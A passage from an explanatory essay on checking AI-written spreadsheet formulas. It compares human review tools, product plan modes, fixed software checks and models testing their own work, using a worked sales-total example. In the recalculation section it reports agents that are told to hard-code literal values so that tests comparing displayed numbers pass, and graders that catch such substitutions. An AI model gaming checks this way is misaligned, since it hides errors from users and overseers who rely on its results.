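The second row matters more, because a person who approved everything would get a perfect score on the first. Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and answer "a tentative yes" to the question of whether ColDeco lets people diagnose generated code correctly. That seems generous, because the limit explains only the attempts that ran out of time. Another 12 ended in a wrong diagnosis, and people in offices are often in a hurry too. However, the faulty programs were also more complicated, which may have made them harder to diagnose.

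Helper columns made no significant difference to the results. On one faulty program, 2 of the 12 people who had them found the bug, compared with 7 of the 12 who worked without them. The bug was at the end of a long chain of conditions, and users had to expand the column four times to reach it. Several people also struggled with the groups of rows, and one said, "I still don't know what it means." Even so, people rated all three features highly.

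The study had no group working without ColDeco, because its designers assumed that having the tool would obviously beat having nothing.

### Stepping through a single formula

Drosos, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested that sort of assumption with a different tool, FxD, a debugger that shows how an Excel formula arrives at its result. For `=F3*1.1` in the sales sheet, it would first replace F3 with 500, labelled with the cell it came from, and then show 550. If F3 itself contains a formula, the user can open that calculation as well. Someone puzzled by the 627 in F4 could open F3 and find a SUMIFS formula where the sales target used to be.

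FxD updates the steps as the user edits the formula, and the user can wait to write it back to the grid until they are confident in it. Colours link each part of the formula to its value in the next step. Hovering over a range previews those cells and the ones around them. If the formula produces an error, FxD marks the step where it first appears.

Twelve experienced spreadsheet users each tried to find the faults in six formulas, three with FxD and three with ordinary Excel. The researchers based the faults on real questions from an Excel forum and on spreadsheet challenges posted online. Participants found the fault in 21 of 36 attempts with each tool, and they were no faster with FxD.

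All 12 participants still said they were likely or very likely to use a finished version of the tool. They rated the amount of information it gave as about right, and that in ordinary Excel as slightly too little. Some blamed their results on too little time to learn the tool, which is plausible after one short tutorial. Others found the list of steps overwhelming for long formulas.

People wrote the formulas in this study, but Gordon and colleagues point out that a formula debugger works equally well on one written by a model. The participants also knew that every formula contained a fault, an advantage that a user approving a change doesn't have.

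The three studies show that people like these tools and can explain what they find useful about them, but not that the tools lead people to approve fewer mistakes. All three were small and short, and a tool that takes practice could do better after a month of daily use.

### What products ask before they write

Commercial products mostly use simpler checks than the research tools do. Copilot's formula suggestions come closest to those tools because they include a description and a preview. For larger jobs, Copilot has a plan mode, introduced in Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026), that lets users review and adjust a step-by-step plan before Copilot updates anything. According to Microsoft, the plan outlines the ranges, worksheets, formulas and assumptions that Copilot would change, and comes with clarifying questions.

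Plan mode isn't the default. When someone does choose it, Microsoft says, the user confirms "the approach", and Copilot then gets to work.

Claude for Excel warns the user before it overwrites existing data. This warning would catch the formula that replaces the sales target in F3, and it is the most direct protection against side effects in any of these products. A wrong formula in an empty cell wouldn't trigger it. The warning is also less informative when the task is to revise existing cells, because the user expects to see it. The add-in's separate confirmations for risky operations matter most when a file may contain hostile instructions.

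OpenAI describes pauses for approval in ChatGPT for Excel, but its help page also suggests that users ask for a plan before big edits. Its sample prompt is "Before editing, outline exactly which tabs/ranges you'll modify." This is useful advice, but the prompt can't prevent edits if the model doesn't follow it.

Gemini in Google Sheets previews many single actions, such as sorting a table or deleting a column. According to Google, Gemini shows a card with details of the proposed action, and the user clicks "Apply" to go ahead. For a formula, the user selects a cell and clicks "Insert". The Undo button for an action lasts only until the user makes another change, which is a good reason to read the card first.

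Google (2026) has since extended Gemini to building and editing entire spreadsheets. ITPro's *Google Workspace just got a huge Gemini update* reports that Gemini draws up a plan for the user to approve for these jobs. Microsoft and Google therefore take a similar approach, in which users can approve small changes directly but approve a plan for big ones.

### Approving a plan and approving a formula

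A plan is attractive because hardly anyone will check hundreds of changed cells one by one, but most people can read a one-page plan. However, a plan is short because it leaves out detail, and many errors are in the detail. In the Procter & Gamble model, a plan to "calculate debt to equity" would have been correct even though Claude's formula was wrong.

For the North sales request, a plan might read: "Add up Amount for rows where Region is North. Put the total in F2." A user who cares about refunds has a fair chance of noticing that the plan doesn't mention them, and Copilot might ask about them. If the plan instead puts the total in F3, the user may remember that F3 holds the target.

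If the user adds "paid orders only" and approves the plan, Copilot could still write the correct formula, the one that returns #VALUE!, or the one that stops at row 7 and returns 420. It could also type in the number 570 instead of a formula. All four fit the plan. A list of the ranges that Copilot will *change* contains only F2, so it doesn't show that the formula *reads* too few rows. If the plan includes the exact formula, the user can check the ranges, but to do that they have to read formulas again.

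A plain-language restatement comes from the finished formula, so it can expose more. For the formula that returns 420, it might look like this:

1. Take rows 2 to 7.
2. Keep the rows where Region is North and Status is Paid.
3. Add up Amount.

The user can now see the mistake, but only if they know that the table runs to row 9. The restatement works better for the formula that returns 650, where the condition about Status is missing. It works best for the hard-coded value, because the only step would be "Put 570 in F2". Liu and colleagues saw Codex do something similar with the astronaut data, when it answered one request with a hard-coded list of averages instead of a calculation.

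A row-level view makes the 420 much easier to question. ColDeco handles generated columns and not single totals, but its method of grouping rows would carry over:

| Region | Status | Counted in the total? | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Paid | Yes | 3 |
| North | Paid | No | 1 |
| North | Refunded | No | 1 |
| South | Paid | No | 2 |
| South | Refunded | No | 1 |

Anyone who knows what they asked for will easily see that the second line is wrong, even if they don't know how SUMIFS works. With the formula that returns 650, the refunded North order would show up as counted.

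For this to work, the view has to show the rows and columns that the formula ignores. If it leaves out those rows, row 8 will be missing from the check as well as from the total. ColDeco displays only the columns that a calculation uses, so with the 650 formula it would hide Status, the one column the user needs to see.

| Fault | Plan | Plain-language restatement | Row-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
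| #VALUE! in F2 | No | Yes, if it gives the row numbers | Yes, and so does the cell itself |
| 420, with row 8 missing | No | Only if the user knows where the table ends | Yes, if it includes every row |
| 570 typed in as a number | No | Yes | Yes, because there is no calculation to split |
| 650, with refunds included | Yes, if the user thinks of refunds | Yes | Yes, if it shows Status |
| Formula placed in F3 | Yes, if it names F3 and the user remembers the target | Only if it names the cell | No |

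Users can best catch misunderstandings by reviewing the plan and silent errors by reviewing the row-level view, so a product that offers only a plan leaves users to find silent errors after the changes take effect.

### Judging a formula without being able to write one

Many people ask a model for a formula because they can't write it themselves, so it may seem pointless to ask them whether the formula is right.

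The tools partly address this by replacing questions about code with questions about the user's own data. In one of Liu and colleagues' problems, people had to find out how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but the model counted the games the city had hosted. Someone who knew a little about American football could spot this mistake without knowing any Python. One participant, whom the researchers give as an example of someone with little or no programming experience, saw "Host City" in the restated steps and knew immediately that it should have been the winner column.

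These studies included few people with limited technical skills, however. Fourteen of Liu and colleagues' 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers, as were 18 of the 24 who tried ColDeco. Everyone in the FxD study reported a lot of spreadsheet experience. The ColDeco participants missed the bug in more than half of their attempts on faulty programs, and beginners would probably do no better.

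Confidence may matter as well as skill. Gordon and colleagues relay an account from a university teacher who let software engineering students use a code-writing model. Confident students quickly accepted or rejected its suggestions, while less confident ones felt intimidated and got stuck trying to understand bad code. This is only an anecdote, but asking users to approve changes does little good if they assume the computer must be right.

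Experience checking other people's work may not help much either. A person reading a colleague's spreadsheet can guess what the colleague was trying to do and where they are likely to have made mistakes. Gordon and colleagues argue that AI makes different kinds of mistakes from people, so such guesses are less reliable when checking its work.

The objection is therefore right about some faults and wrong about others. Only the user can say whether refunds belong in the total, and they can do so even if they have never heard of SUMIFS. They could also check that a formula covers every row of the table, but they would have to compare its range with the last row of data for every formula the model writes. A program can make that comparison instead, because it doesn't depend on what the data means.

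## The case for fixed checks run by the program

Comparing a formula's range with the last row of a table is dull work, but a program can do it for every formula in a workbook within seconds. People who favour fixed checks want software to do as much of the checking as possible this way, using prewritten rules and an engine that calculates the results.

One attraction of fixed checks is that a rule such as "SUMIFS needs ranges of equal size" gives the same result every time it is applied to the same formula, while an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

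Fixed checks are also unaffected by fatigue. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, report that software teams limit code-reading sessions to about 100 statements, because people miss more errors in longer sessions. If one cell counts as one statement, the average task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* would take six sessions. Aurigemma and Panko add that, in their experience, a commercial inspection of a spreadsheet takes three to five people about 50 hours each.

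A model's misunderstanding of a request also doesn't affect a fixed rule. A model that took "sales" to include refunds may well make the same mistake when it reviews its own formula. A rule about ranges avoids that mistake because it doesn't use the request, but for the same reason it can't detect a misreading.

### Checking one formula at a time

The weakest check is parsing, which breaks a formula into its parts and confirms that the brackets match and every function exists. It would reject a made-up function such as TOTALIFS. But every formula in the North sales example passes, including the wrong ones, and the parser can't check the typed-in 570 because it is a number, not a formula.

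A check on the shape of the ranges does a little better, because it can reject the formula that returns #VALUE! before it reaches the sheet. But it still passes the formula that returns 420, because that formula's three ranges have the same shape.

To catch the 420, the program has to compare the formula with the table around it and detect that the formula stops two rows early. This rule is useful, but it would also flag a formula that a user had deliberately limited to the first six orders, and only the user could identify that as a false alarm.

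Other checks look at types, such as number, date or text. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes one such method, which Cheng developed with a colleague, Rival. It uses static analysis, which examines formulas without running them on the actual data. The software replaces each value with its type, so 123 becomes "Number", and treats any table that may grow as a range with an unknown number of rows. It then works through the formulas, the possible user inputs and any macros until its description of the workbook stops changing. The final description covers every state the workbook could reach, and possibly some that it never will.

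The analysis covers future data as well as current data. For example, F4 holds `=F3*1.1` and correctly shows 550. If somebody later types "TBC" into F3, F4 will show #VALUE!. An analysis that allows for text in F3 can warn about this in advance, but it may also warn about entries nobody will ever make.

Cheng suggests running checks like these on AI-written formulas before users see them, or sending the failures back to the model to fix. The idea is sensible, but Cheng, whose company sells AI spreadsheet tools, doesn't test it. These checks would help little with the North total, because the formulas that return 420 and 650 both add up numbers, as they should.

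### Comparing a formula with its neighbours

People usually copy a formula down a column or across a row, so a formula that differs from those around it is suspicious. Barowy, Berger and Zorn (2018) used this idea to build ExceLint, a tool for Excel.

ExceLint first records where each formula's inputs lie relative to the formula. If C10 contains `=SUM(C5:C9)`, its inputs are five, four, three, two and one rows above it. ExceLint adds these distances to get a "fingerprint" of 15 rows up and no columns across. `=SUM(D5:D9)` in D10 has the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't depend on which function the formula uses, so swapping SUM for AVERAGE wouldn't change it.

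Next, ExceLint divides the sheet into rectangles of cells with matching fingerprints and measures how disorderly the layout is. The measure is normalised entropy:

η = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n

Here n is the number of cells and pᵢ is the share of them in region i. Suppose one formula in a column of six totals adds up four weeks of hours and the other five add up only three. For these six cells alone, the shares are 1/6 and 5/6, and η is about 0.25. If the odd formula matched the others, there would be one region and η would be 0. ExceLint flags a cell when a small change like this would make the layout simpler.

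Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint on 70 real workbooks, and it took a median of five seconds each. They report that on average 64% of its flags in a workbook were right and that it found 62% of the errors. The 64% is inflated because they counted its precision as perfect whenever it flagged nothing, which happened in 33 workbooks, 11 of which contained errors. Across all the workbooks, it raised 89 correct flags and 223 false alarms, so a user would investigate about five false alarms for every two real errors. An older tool, CUSTODES, did far worse, with 52 correct flags and 1,816 false alarms, though its designers built it to find suspicious patterns rather than definite errors.

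ExceLint also found a famous mistake in the spreadsheet behind an influential 2010 paper on government debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The averages left out five of the 20 countries because the range stopped too soon, which is the same kind of fault as the 420. Sixteen formulas had the short range and the four next to them had the full one. ExceLint assumes that the smaller group is wrong, so it flagged the four correct formulas. But it highlighted both groups, so anyone looking at them could see which one missed some countries.

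A bigger worry with AI is that an agent may write one formula and copy it everywhere, so that the copies agree with one another whether or not they are right. Thorne and Collins (2026) make the same point about AI-generated formulas in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*. Comparing a formula with its neighbours is therefore most useful when an agent edits part of a workbook that people have already built. It can't help with F2 in the North sheet, which has no similar formulas near it.

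### Recalculating the workbook

An Excel file stores the text of each formula and, separately, the last result that a spreadsheet program calculated for it. When someone types a formula into Excel, the program fills in both. Many agents instead edit the file outside Excel, often with the Python library openpyxl, which writes the formula's text but doesn't calculate its result. Nous Research, an AI company, warns in the spreadsheet instructions for its Hermes agent that stored results exist only if a spreadsheet program last saved the file. Until such a program saves the file, any script that reads the stored results finds blanks.

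Some agents have learned to avoid this problem in a bad way, by writing values instead of formulas. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of work). After a round of SpreadsheetBench tasks with GPT-5.4, the new instructions were to work out each answer in Python and write "the resulting literal value" into the cell. The agent was to leave a formula only if somebody would inspect the formula's text and didn't need the result. The spreadsheet instructions in *HybridCUA* (2026), a study of agents that use both the screen and typed commands, also call for literal values.

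That is a good way to pass a test that compares displayed numbers. In the North sheet, it would deliberately hard-code 570 in F2.

The recalculation check removes the excuse:

1. The agent saves the workbook, and a script opens it in a spreadsheet engine such as Excel or the free program LibreOffice.
2. The engine calculates every formula.
3. The script reads the results back and lists any cells that show errors such as #VALUE! or #REF!.
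4. The agent fixes those cells and runs the check again.

*Skill Transfer* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to search for error values, confirm that the values are plausible, and try two or three references before building the whole model. Only the search for error values is a fixed check, because somebody has to judge what is plausible.

Not every system benefits from such checks. *SheetAlign* (2026) recalculated its agent's workbooks in Excel, but only for the final grading, so the results couldn't guide the agent's repairs. Nous Research lets an agent mark a file so that Excel recalculates it on opening, which means the user may be the first to see the numbers. Its recalculation script also exits with the standard success code when LibreOffice is missing. The script does report that it recalculated nothing, but a program that looked only at the exit code would treat an unchecked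 workbook as checked.

In the North example, a search for error values finds only the #VALUE! error. Two additions make recalculation much more useful. The program can compare every cell with its earlier contents, which would expose the overwritten sales target in F3. It can also change an input on a copy of the workbook, for example by marking a paid order as refunded. A correct formula would update, while a typed-in 570 would not change. Grossman and Hsu changed inputs for the same reason when they tested Claude's models, and a program could do this after every edit.

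### Containing a script

A script can change many cells at once, and sometimes things outside the workbook, so checking one result isn't enough. Software can limit the damage by running the script in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own copies of the files it needs. Anthropic runs its ready-made skills for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files in a container of this kind. A faulty script can ruin the copy of the workbook in the container, but the user's original stays intact unless someone replaces it with the new version.

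Permissions limit what a script can reach when it runs on live files, so a faulty Office Script can do less damage outside the workbook than a faulty VBA macro. These limits work even if nobody reads the code.

Permissions don't show that the result is right. The script from *Spreadsheet-RL* that skipped a column was deleting columns, as the user had asked, so no sensible permission would have stopped it. A program could have caught the mistake by running the script on a copy and confirming that no remaining header contained the forbidden word. It could also have confirmed that every other column was still there. Both checks come straight from the user's request.

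### How many errors auditing software finds

Companies sold software for finding spreadsheet errors long before language models could write formulas. Aurigemma and Panko tested two such tools, Excel's Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional, on 44 workbooks built by business students. The students had made 97 errors in these workbooks. Five other students, who knew where the errors were, recorded whether each tool had flagged them in a way that would help an inspector. In a separate group, each student searched one workbook without knowing whether it contained errors.

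The people found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. Aurigemma and Panko put the tools' detection rate at 0.52%, but they counted each error ten times, once for each pairing of a student and a tool, which makes the tools look worse than they were. Pooled together, the tools usefully flagged 5 of the 97 errors, or about 5%, which is still very poor.

All five of those flags came from one student's records. The software should flag the same cells for everyone, so the students probably disagreed about which flags were useful.

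Earlier studies had found that tools did much better, but most of them used errors that researchers had planted. Aurigemma and Panko describe one by Warren Anderson in 2004, which compared 11 tools with 65 people:

| Planted error | Found by tools | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 82% | 15% |
| Incomplete range | 55% | 52% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 18% | 58% |
| Wrong order of operations | 9% | 57% |
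| Typing error in the data | 0% | 32% |

The tools were best at finding faults that leave a trace in the file. In the students' workbooks, 84% of the errors were planning errors, where the person had the wrong idea before typing anything. A tool has no access to that idea, and the formula that carries it out may look normal.

One study did find that tools worked well on real business workbooks. In 2008 Powell, Baker and Lawson reported that maps of the formulas' layout and automated tests had found about 80% of the errors in 50 workbooks, leaving about 18% for people to find by reading the formulas. However, the tools went first, and the percentages count only the errors that were found. The inspectors spent little more than three hours on each workbook and didn't speak to the people who had built it, so they could easily have missed planning errors. Aurigemma and Panko tested only flags,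 not maps, which were the most productive method in the 2008 study.

The more pessimistic result probably applies better to large AI-built workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues found that most numerical errors in their benchmark came from misread instructions or poor judgement, which are also planning errors.

Tools can also give people false confidence. In *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed eight auditors a presentation of PerfectXL, a tool from a company that Hermans founded. Most liked its maps of a workbook's structure, and half had doubts about its risk warnings. One said of its colours, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct."

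### Tests from the user's examples

A user can give the program something better to check against by writing down a few correct answers. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (Thorne and Sarkar, 2025) proposes that users do this before asking for a formula. The idea comes from software engineers, who often write tests first and then work on the code until it passes.

One example is a discount that grows with the size of an order. In the tests, a £100 order should cost £95, a £499.99 order £474.99 and a £500 order £450. These expected prices settle questions that "5% off orders over £100" would leave open, such as whether an order of exactly £100 qualifies. To write these tests, the user needs to know the discount policy but not how to write nested IF functions.

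Somebody still has to run the tests. Thorne and Sarkar gave their examples to ChatGPT and published the formulas it wrote. One calculates compound interest, and under its tests a starting sum of zero should return "Invalid input". The formula rejects only negative numbers, so it returns 0. The test may be wrong, since zero earns no interest, but running it would have shown the mismatch.

Nobody seems to have tried the proposal on spreadsheet users yet. Thorne and Sarkar describe a planned experiment in which 40 to 50 computing students would build a to-do list program in Python. No results appear to have followed, and even good ones would be weak evidence about office workers using Excel. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) sets out a similar experiment for programmers, also without results. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary code. Thorne and Sarkar cite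 a 2024 study by Mathews and Nagappan in which models solved more programming problems when the prompt included tests.

Tests are also harder to write for a large model than for a discount. The tester has to know the correct answer, and Aurigemma and Panko point out that for a complex workbook, the only way to find it may be to build a second workbook.

### Reconciling with an independent total

The right answer is often already in another record, so the user doesn't have to work it out. Reconciliation means comparing a result with a figure from another source, such as a bank statement or last month's accounts.

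Thorne and Collins argue for fixed checks run by the program, drawing on the "horror stories" collected by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). They classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 and found that 71 came from ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry or data handling. In 1995 the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign, which turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain, and had to take back a promised dividend. In 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105 million in education funding instead of $25 million because a row had shifted.

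They recommend simple checks before anyone relies on a spreadsheet. The number of rows should be plausible, the signs, dates and units should make sense, and the subtotals should add up to a total that agrees with an independent source. They give the example of Crypto.com, which overpaid a refund by transferring A$10.5 million and didn't notice for seven months, because no check compared the payment with the intended refund.

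The argument is persuasive, but Thorne and Collins didn't measure how many of the 71 mistakes these checks would have caught, or how many false alarms they would raise. The collection also contains only failures that became public, so it can't show how often such checks already work. In 12 of the other incidents, a shared file contained hidden data, such as rows of personal details, which comparing totals wouldn't normally reveal.

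The North sheet shows how much a check depends on the figure chosen for it. All eight amounts add up to 1,050. Paid orders should come to 570 in the North and 310 in the South, and refunds to 170, which also makes 1,050. If F2 shows 420 instead of 570, the sum falls short by 150, the amount in the missing row.

Now suppose the model includes refunds everywhere. It reports 650 for the North and 400 for the South, which also add up to 1,050. The check passes because the model applied the same misreading to both regions. A record of payments received from customers in the North, net of refunds, would show 570, exposing the error.

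### Telling 570 from 650

The table shows what each check would catch in the North example. The user's test is a small made-up table with one paid and one refunded order in the North.

| Check | #VALUE! in F2 | 420 | Typed-in 570 | 650 | Formula in F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and function names | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ranges of equal size | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Range reaches the end of the table | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
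| Types | No | No | No | No | No |
| Neighbouring formulas | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recalculation, looking for error values | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recalculation, comparing with the old workbook | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recalculation with a changed input | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| User's test | Yes | Only if it fills row 8 or 9 | Yes | Yes | Only that F2 is empty |
| Independent total of 570 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only that F2 is empty |

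Every check above the last two rows misses the 650, and a more sophisticated rule of the same kind would miss it too. The formula is valid, covers the whole table and gives the correct total for all orders in the North. If the user had wanted refunds included, the same formula in the same workbook would be right. A program that checks only the workbook would have to give the same verdict in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

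A workbook's labels don't settle what a formula should count either. *Cellery* (Yim, Peechara and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 real workbooks and found cells that label nearby data in 22 of them, but ordinary spreadsheet programs treat such labels like any other value. Even a program that could interpret the label "Refunded" couldn't tell from it whether the company counts refunded orders as sales.

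Supporters of fixed checks reply, with good reason, that tests and reconciliations *are* statements of what the user meant. Someone who writes that a paid order of 100 and a refunded order of 80 should give 100 has defined "sales" precisely enough for a program to enforce. The formula behind the 650 would return 180 and fail the test. An approval also covers only one change, but the user can reuse a test or a reconciliation, which can run every night alongside a scheduled script when nobody is there to approve anything.

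It is hard to get people to write such statements. A user who forgot to mention refunds in the request may also forget them in the test. Thorne and Sarkar expect that working through examples will make people notice what they left out, which is plausible but untested. A model could write the tests instead, but if it has misread the request, its tests will probably treat 650 as correct.

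## The case for letting the model test and revise its own work

Unlike fixed rules, a model can read the request, the workbook and the result together, judge whether the answer makes sense, and repair it before the user sees it. People who favour letting the model check its own work think this is worth the risk that its tests will share its mistakes.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SheetCompass*, give an example. An agent had to calculate revenue from tables of quantities, retail prices and discounts. One discount was 0.15, and the agent subtracted it as if it were an amount of money:

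revenue = quantity × retail price − discount

For ten items at $20 each, that would give $199.85. The formula is valid and returns a believable number, so parsing, type checks and a search for error values would all pass it. A second agent, whose job was to check the result, objected that a discount between 0 and 1 is much more likely to be a rate. The system then rewrote the formula:

revenue = quantity × retail price × (1 − discount)

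The same order now comes to $170.

### Microsoft's loop

Microsoft's agent for Excel checks its work in a similar way. It studies a summary of the workbook, plans, runs code and tries again if the result falls short. According to tmobrien, the model writes lightweight tests before each action that set out what the action should produce. It then does all the calculations on the grid instead of typing in values. It uses a condensed guide to Excel's functions and commands because the full set is too large for it to handle. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete.

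The tests are meant to catch wrong results that produce no error message. A model has no basis for questioning a result such as 420 in F2 unless it has already worked out a condition that the right answer must meet. Doing the calculations in spreadsheet cells helps prevent hard-coded values and leaves formulas that a person can trace later. Users can review the plan first in Microsoft's plan mode, but the rest of the process needs no input from them.

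The loop depends on a model that can learn from a failed attempt. In Microsoft's *How Excel got agentic*, Mukul Singh, who worked on the agent, recalls testing o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. When o1 tried to create a pivot table, a kind of summary table, on top of existing data, Excel returned an error. Earlier models would repeat the mistake or give up, but o1 tried to recover. It still couldn't finish complex tasks, even after 20 or 30 steps, but the team took the attempt as a sign that the approach could work.

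tmobrien reports "double-digit accuracy improvements" from the tests, but gives no figures to support this. The post doesn't name the tasks, describe the version without tests, or say whether the gain is in percentage points. (A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 10% but only five points.) The agent's published SpreadsheetBench score doesn't help, because there is no score for the same agent without the tests. The claim also dates from September 2025, and Microsoft has since added newer models, which may gain more or less from testing.

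### One loop on the North total

In the North sales example, suppose the model understands that the user wants only paid orders but writes the formula that stops at row 7. A test it writes can catch that error. If the model instead covers the whole table but takes "sales" to include refunds, its test can't catch the mistake.

| Step | Formula stops at row 7 | Model includes refunds |
|---|---|---|
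| Test written beforehand | The formula must cover all eight rows of orders | The formula must cover all eight rows, and the result must equal the sum of every North order, 650 |
| Result in F2 | 420 | 650 |
| Outcome of the test | Fails, because the formula covers six rows | Passes |
| Repair | The model extends the ranges to row 9 | None |
| Final result | 570 | 650 |

The 420 is a slip, because the model meant to include every order. It based its test on the size of the table, so the test didn't repeat the slip. The 650 comes from a mistaken belief about what the user wants, and both the formula and the test rely on that belief. The model would still get 650 if it added up the North orders one by one or recalculated them in Python.

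The agent in He and colleagues' example had also misunderstood something, but its mistake was visible in the data because 15 cents is an odd discount on a large order. Nothing in the North sheet makes 650 look odd. A careful model might notice that its formula ignores the Status column and ask the user about refunds, but testing the formula can't show how the user wants refunds handled.

### What the test-writer needs to know

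Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this matters in ordinary programming. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some of the rules, such as what to do with invalid input. One of those models, Sonnet 4.6, also wrote the tests for every function, including those it had written, and functions that failed went back for repair. The researchers then judged the final code with their own hidden tests.

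Of the 48 functions, 30 had bugs. The number caught depended mostly on what the test-writer knew:

| What the test-writer received | Bugs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the full rules, with one test for each | 30 |

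The comparison favours the last two test-writers, because many of the bugs broke rules that only they had seen. But a user who knows that refunds don't count and hasn't told the model has the same advantage over it. Writing more tests does little good until "paid orders only" is in the rules, and then a test can catch the 650.

Guessing the missing rules can also do harm. On three trickier tasks, the test-writer that had only the request and the advice about edge cases failed correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for the one that had the rules. In another task, a function had to write out a length of time. The right answer for one hour was "1h", but the test required "1h 0m 0s", so the repair was aimed at the wrong answer. Similarly, a model that treats refunds as sales could change a correct 570 to 650.

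The timing of the tests also matters, because a model that reads a faulty formula before writing them may treat the fault as intended. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls the results "misguided tests", and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) warns that tests based on existing code capture what the code does instead of what it should do. A model that has read the formula behind the 420 might conclude that the user wanted only the first six orders. Microsoft's agent avoids this at first by writing its tests before it acts, but by the second round it has already seen its own formula.

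Even sensible tests may add less than expected. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied agents solving 500 real programming problems. They encouraged two models to write new test files and told two others not to. The number of problems each model solved changed by 0 to 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the models told not to write tests, used 49% fewer input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and is usually billed for) and solved 304 problems instead of 317.

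These agents could still run quick checks and any tests that came with the software. Workbooks rarely come with tests, so the tests a model writes may be more useful there, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Who looks at the result

A model can check its work by rereading it, without running anything. Haeri and Ghelichi also tested this. The smallest Claude model broke three correct functions and fixed none, the middle one improved from 38% to 50% correct, and the largest stayed at 54%. Rereading is even less promising for an agent that edits the file outside Excel, because it can read the formula it wrote but not the 420 that the formula produces.

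Running its work gives the model new information it can use to revise. *SheetCraft* turns each user message into a program, runs it on a copy of the workbook and returns any errors to the model for repair, up to a fixed number of attempts. In one example, a user built a project tracker over four messages, adding customers and contracts before asking for reminders about signing and legal review. Each program had to use the tables and names created by earlier ones, so a wrong name could cause a crash, which the model could then fix. But a formula can return a wrong number without crashing, so someone still has to check the result.

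SheetCompass gives the job of checking to a separate agent called the reflector. An explorer agent breaks the request into steps and finds the relevant tables and columns, and a programmer agent writes and runs the code. The reflector turns the request into a checklist, then compares the checklist with statistics about the workbook before and after the change and a summary of the differences. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or suspicious. If it finds a problem, it sends notes back to the explorer and the work starts again.

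He and colleagues removed the reflector to see how much it contributed, with GPT-5 as the underlying model:

| Test | With reflector | Without reflector |
|---|---|---|
| SheetCopilotBench: correct | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| SheetCopilotBench: code ran | 96.4% | 94.5% |
| SheetRM: correct | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| SheetRM: code ran | 94.2% | 92.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench: correct in every test workbook | 22.0% | 16.2% |

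Without the reflector, the code ran almost as often but gave the right answer much less often. That suggests the reflector mostly catches silent errors.

This is the best published evidence for letting models check spreadsheet work, but it has gaps. Removing the reflector also removes the second attempt its notes trigger, so the gain may come partly from trying again. He and colleagues didn't test a version in which the programmer received the same before-and-after comparison and judged its own work. They used only about 90 SheetRM tasks, so the difference there is six or seven tasks. The system also scores far below the leading commercial agents on SpreadsheetBench, and those agents may leave fewer errors for a reflector to catch.

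Checking also contributed less than the system's map of how the workbook's tables and columns relate. Removing the map cut the SheetCopilotBench score to 56.4%, a bigger loss than removing the reflector caused. *SheetBrain* (2025) reports a similar experiment with another spreadsheet agent. Removing the module that studies the workbook first lowered the score by 3.3%, and removing the module that checks the work lowered it by about as much.

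Splitting the work between agents is also common outside spreadsheets. Anthropic describes using one agent to write software and another to evaluate it during long programming jobs. Its engineers first had to write criteria that let the evaluator grade matters of taste. The reflector's checklist serves the same purpose, and it can only be as good as the reflector's interpretation of the request.

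### AI graders

Companies and researchers also use models to grade finished workbooks, mainly to find out whether an agent is improving. According to tmobrien, Microsoft's graders check whether the agent did what the user intended, the output was accurate and verifiable, it felt native to Excel, and the experience was satisfying. Microsoft uses these graders in its own tests and to measure how well the agent serves real users.

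*Finch* (2025), a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting jobs, explains how such a grader can handle large files. When a job involves editing a workbook, the software lists every change the agent made and every change in a reference solution. The grader, GPT-5-mini, receives both lists, along with excerpts from the edited sheets and screenshots of the layout. It then passes or fails the whole job. It doesn't require an exact match with the reference, but it penalises changes the user didn't ask for.

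The grader agreed with people on 82.1% of ChatGPT's jobs and 90.2% of Claude's. It passed slightly more of ChatGPT's jobs than people did (41.9% versus 38.4%). People had failed about a quarter of the jobs it passed. In some disagreements the grader was right, such as when an agent had replaced formulas with fixed values, which are hard to spot on screen.

Yen and colleagues required their grader to give a verdict on each criterion and, for each failure, to list the cells involved and explain the problem. In one workbook, it pointed to a row of typed-in dates that wouldn't update if the model's start date changed. The researchers also planted 54 faults in correct workbooks, and the grader caught 50 of them, including all six faulty ranges and all five hard-coded values.

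Those results probably overstate what a model could do while the user waits. Both graders had a reference solution, and a user who asks for a new total doesn't have one. A grader given the correct answer, 570, will easily reject 650, but a reflector with only the request and the workbook may not.

### When to stop

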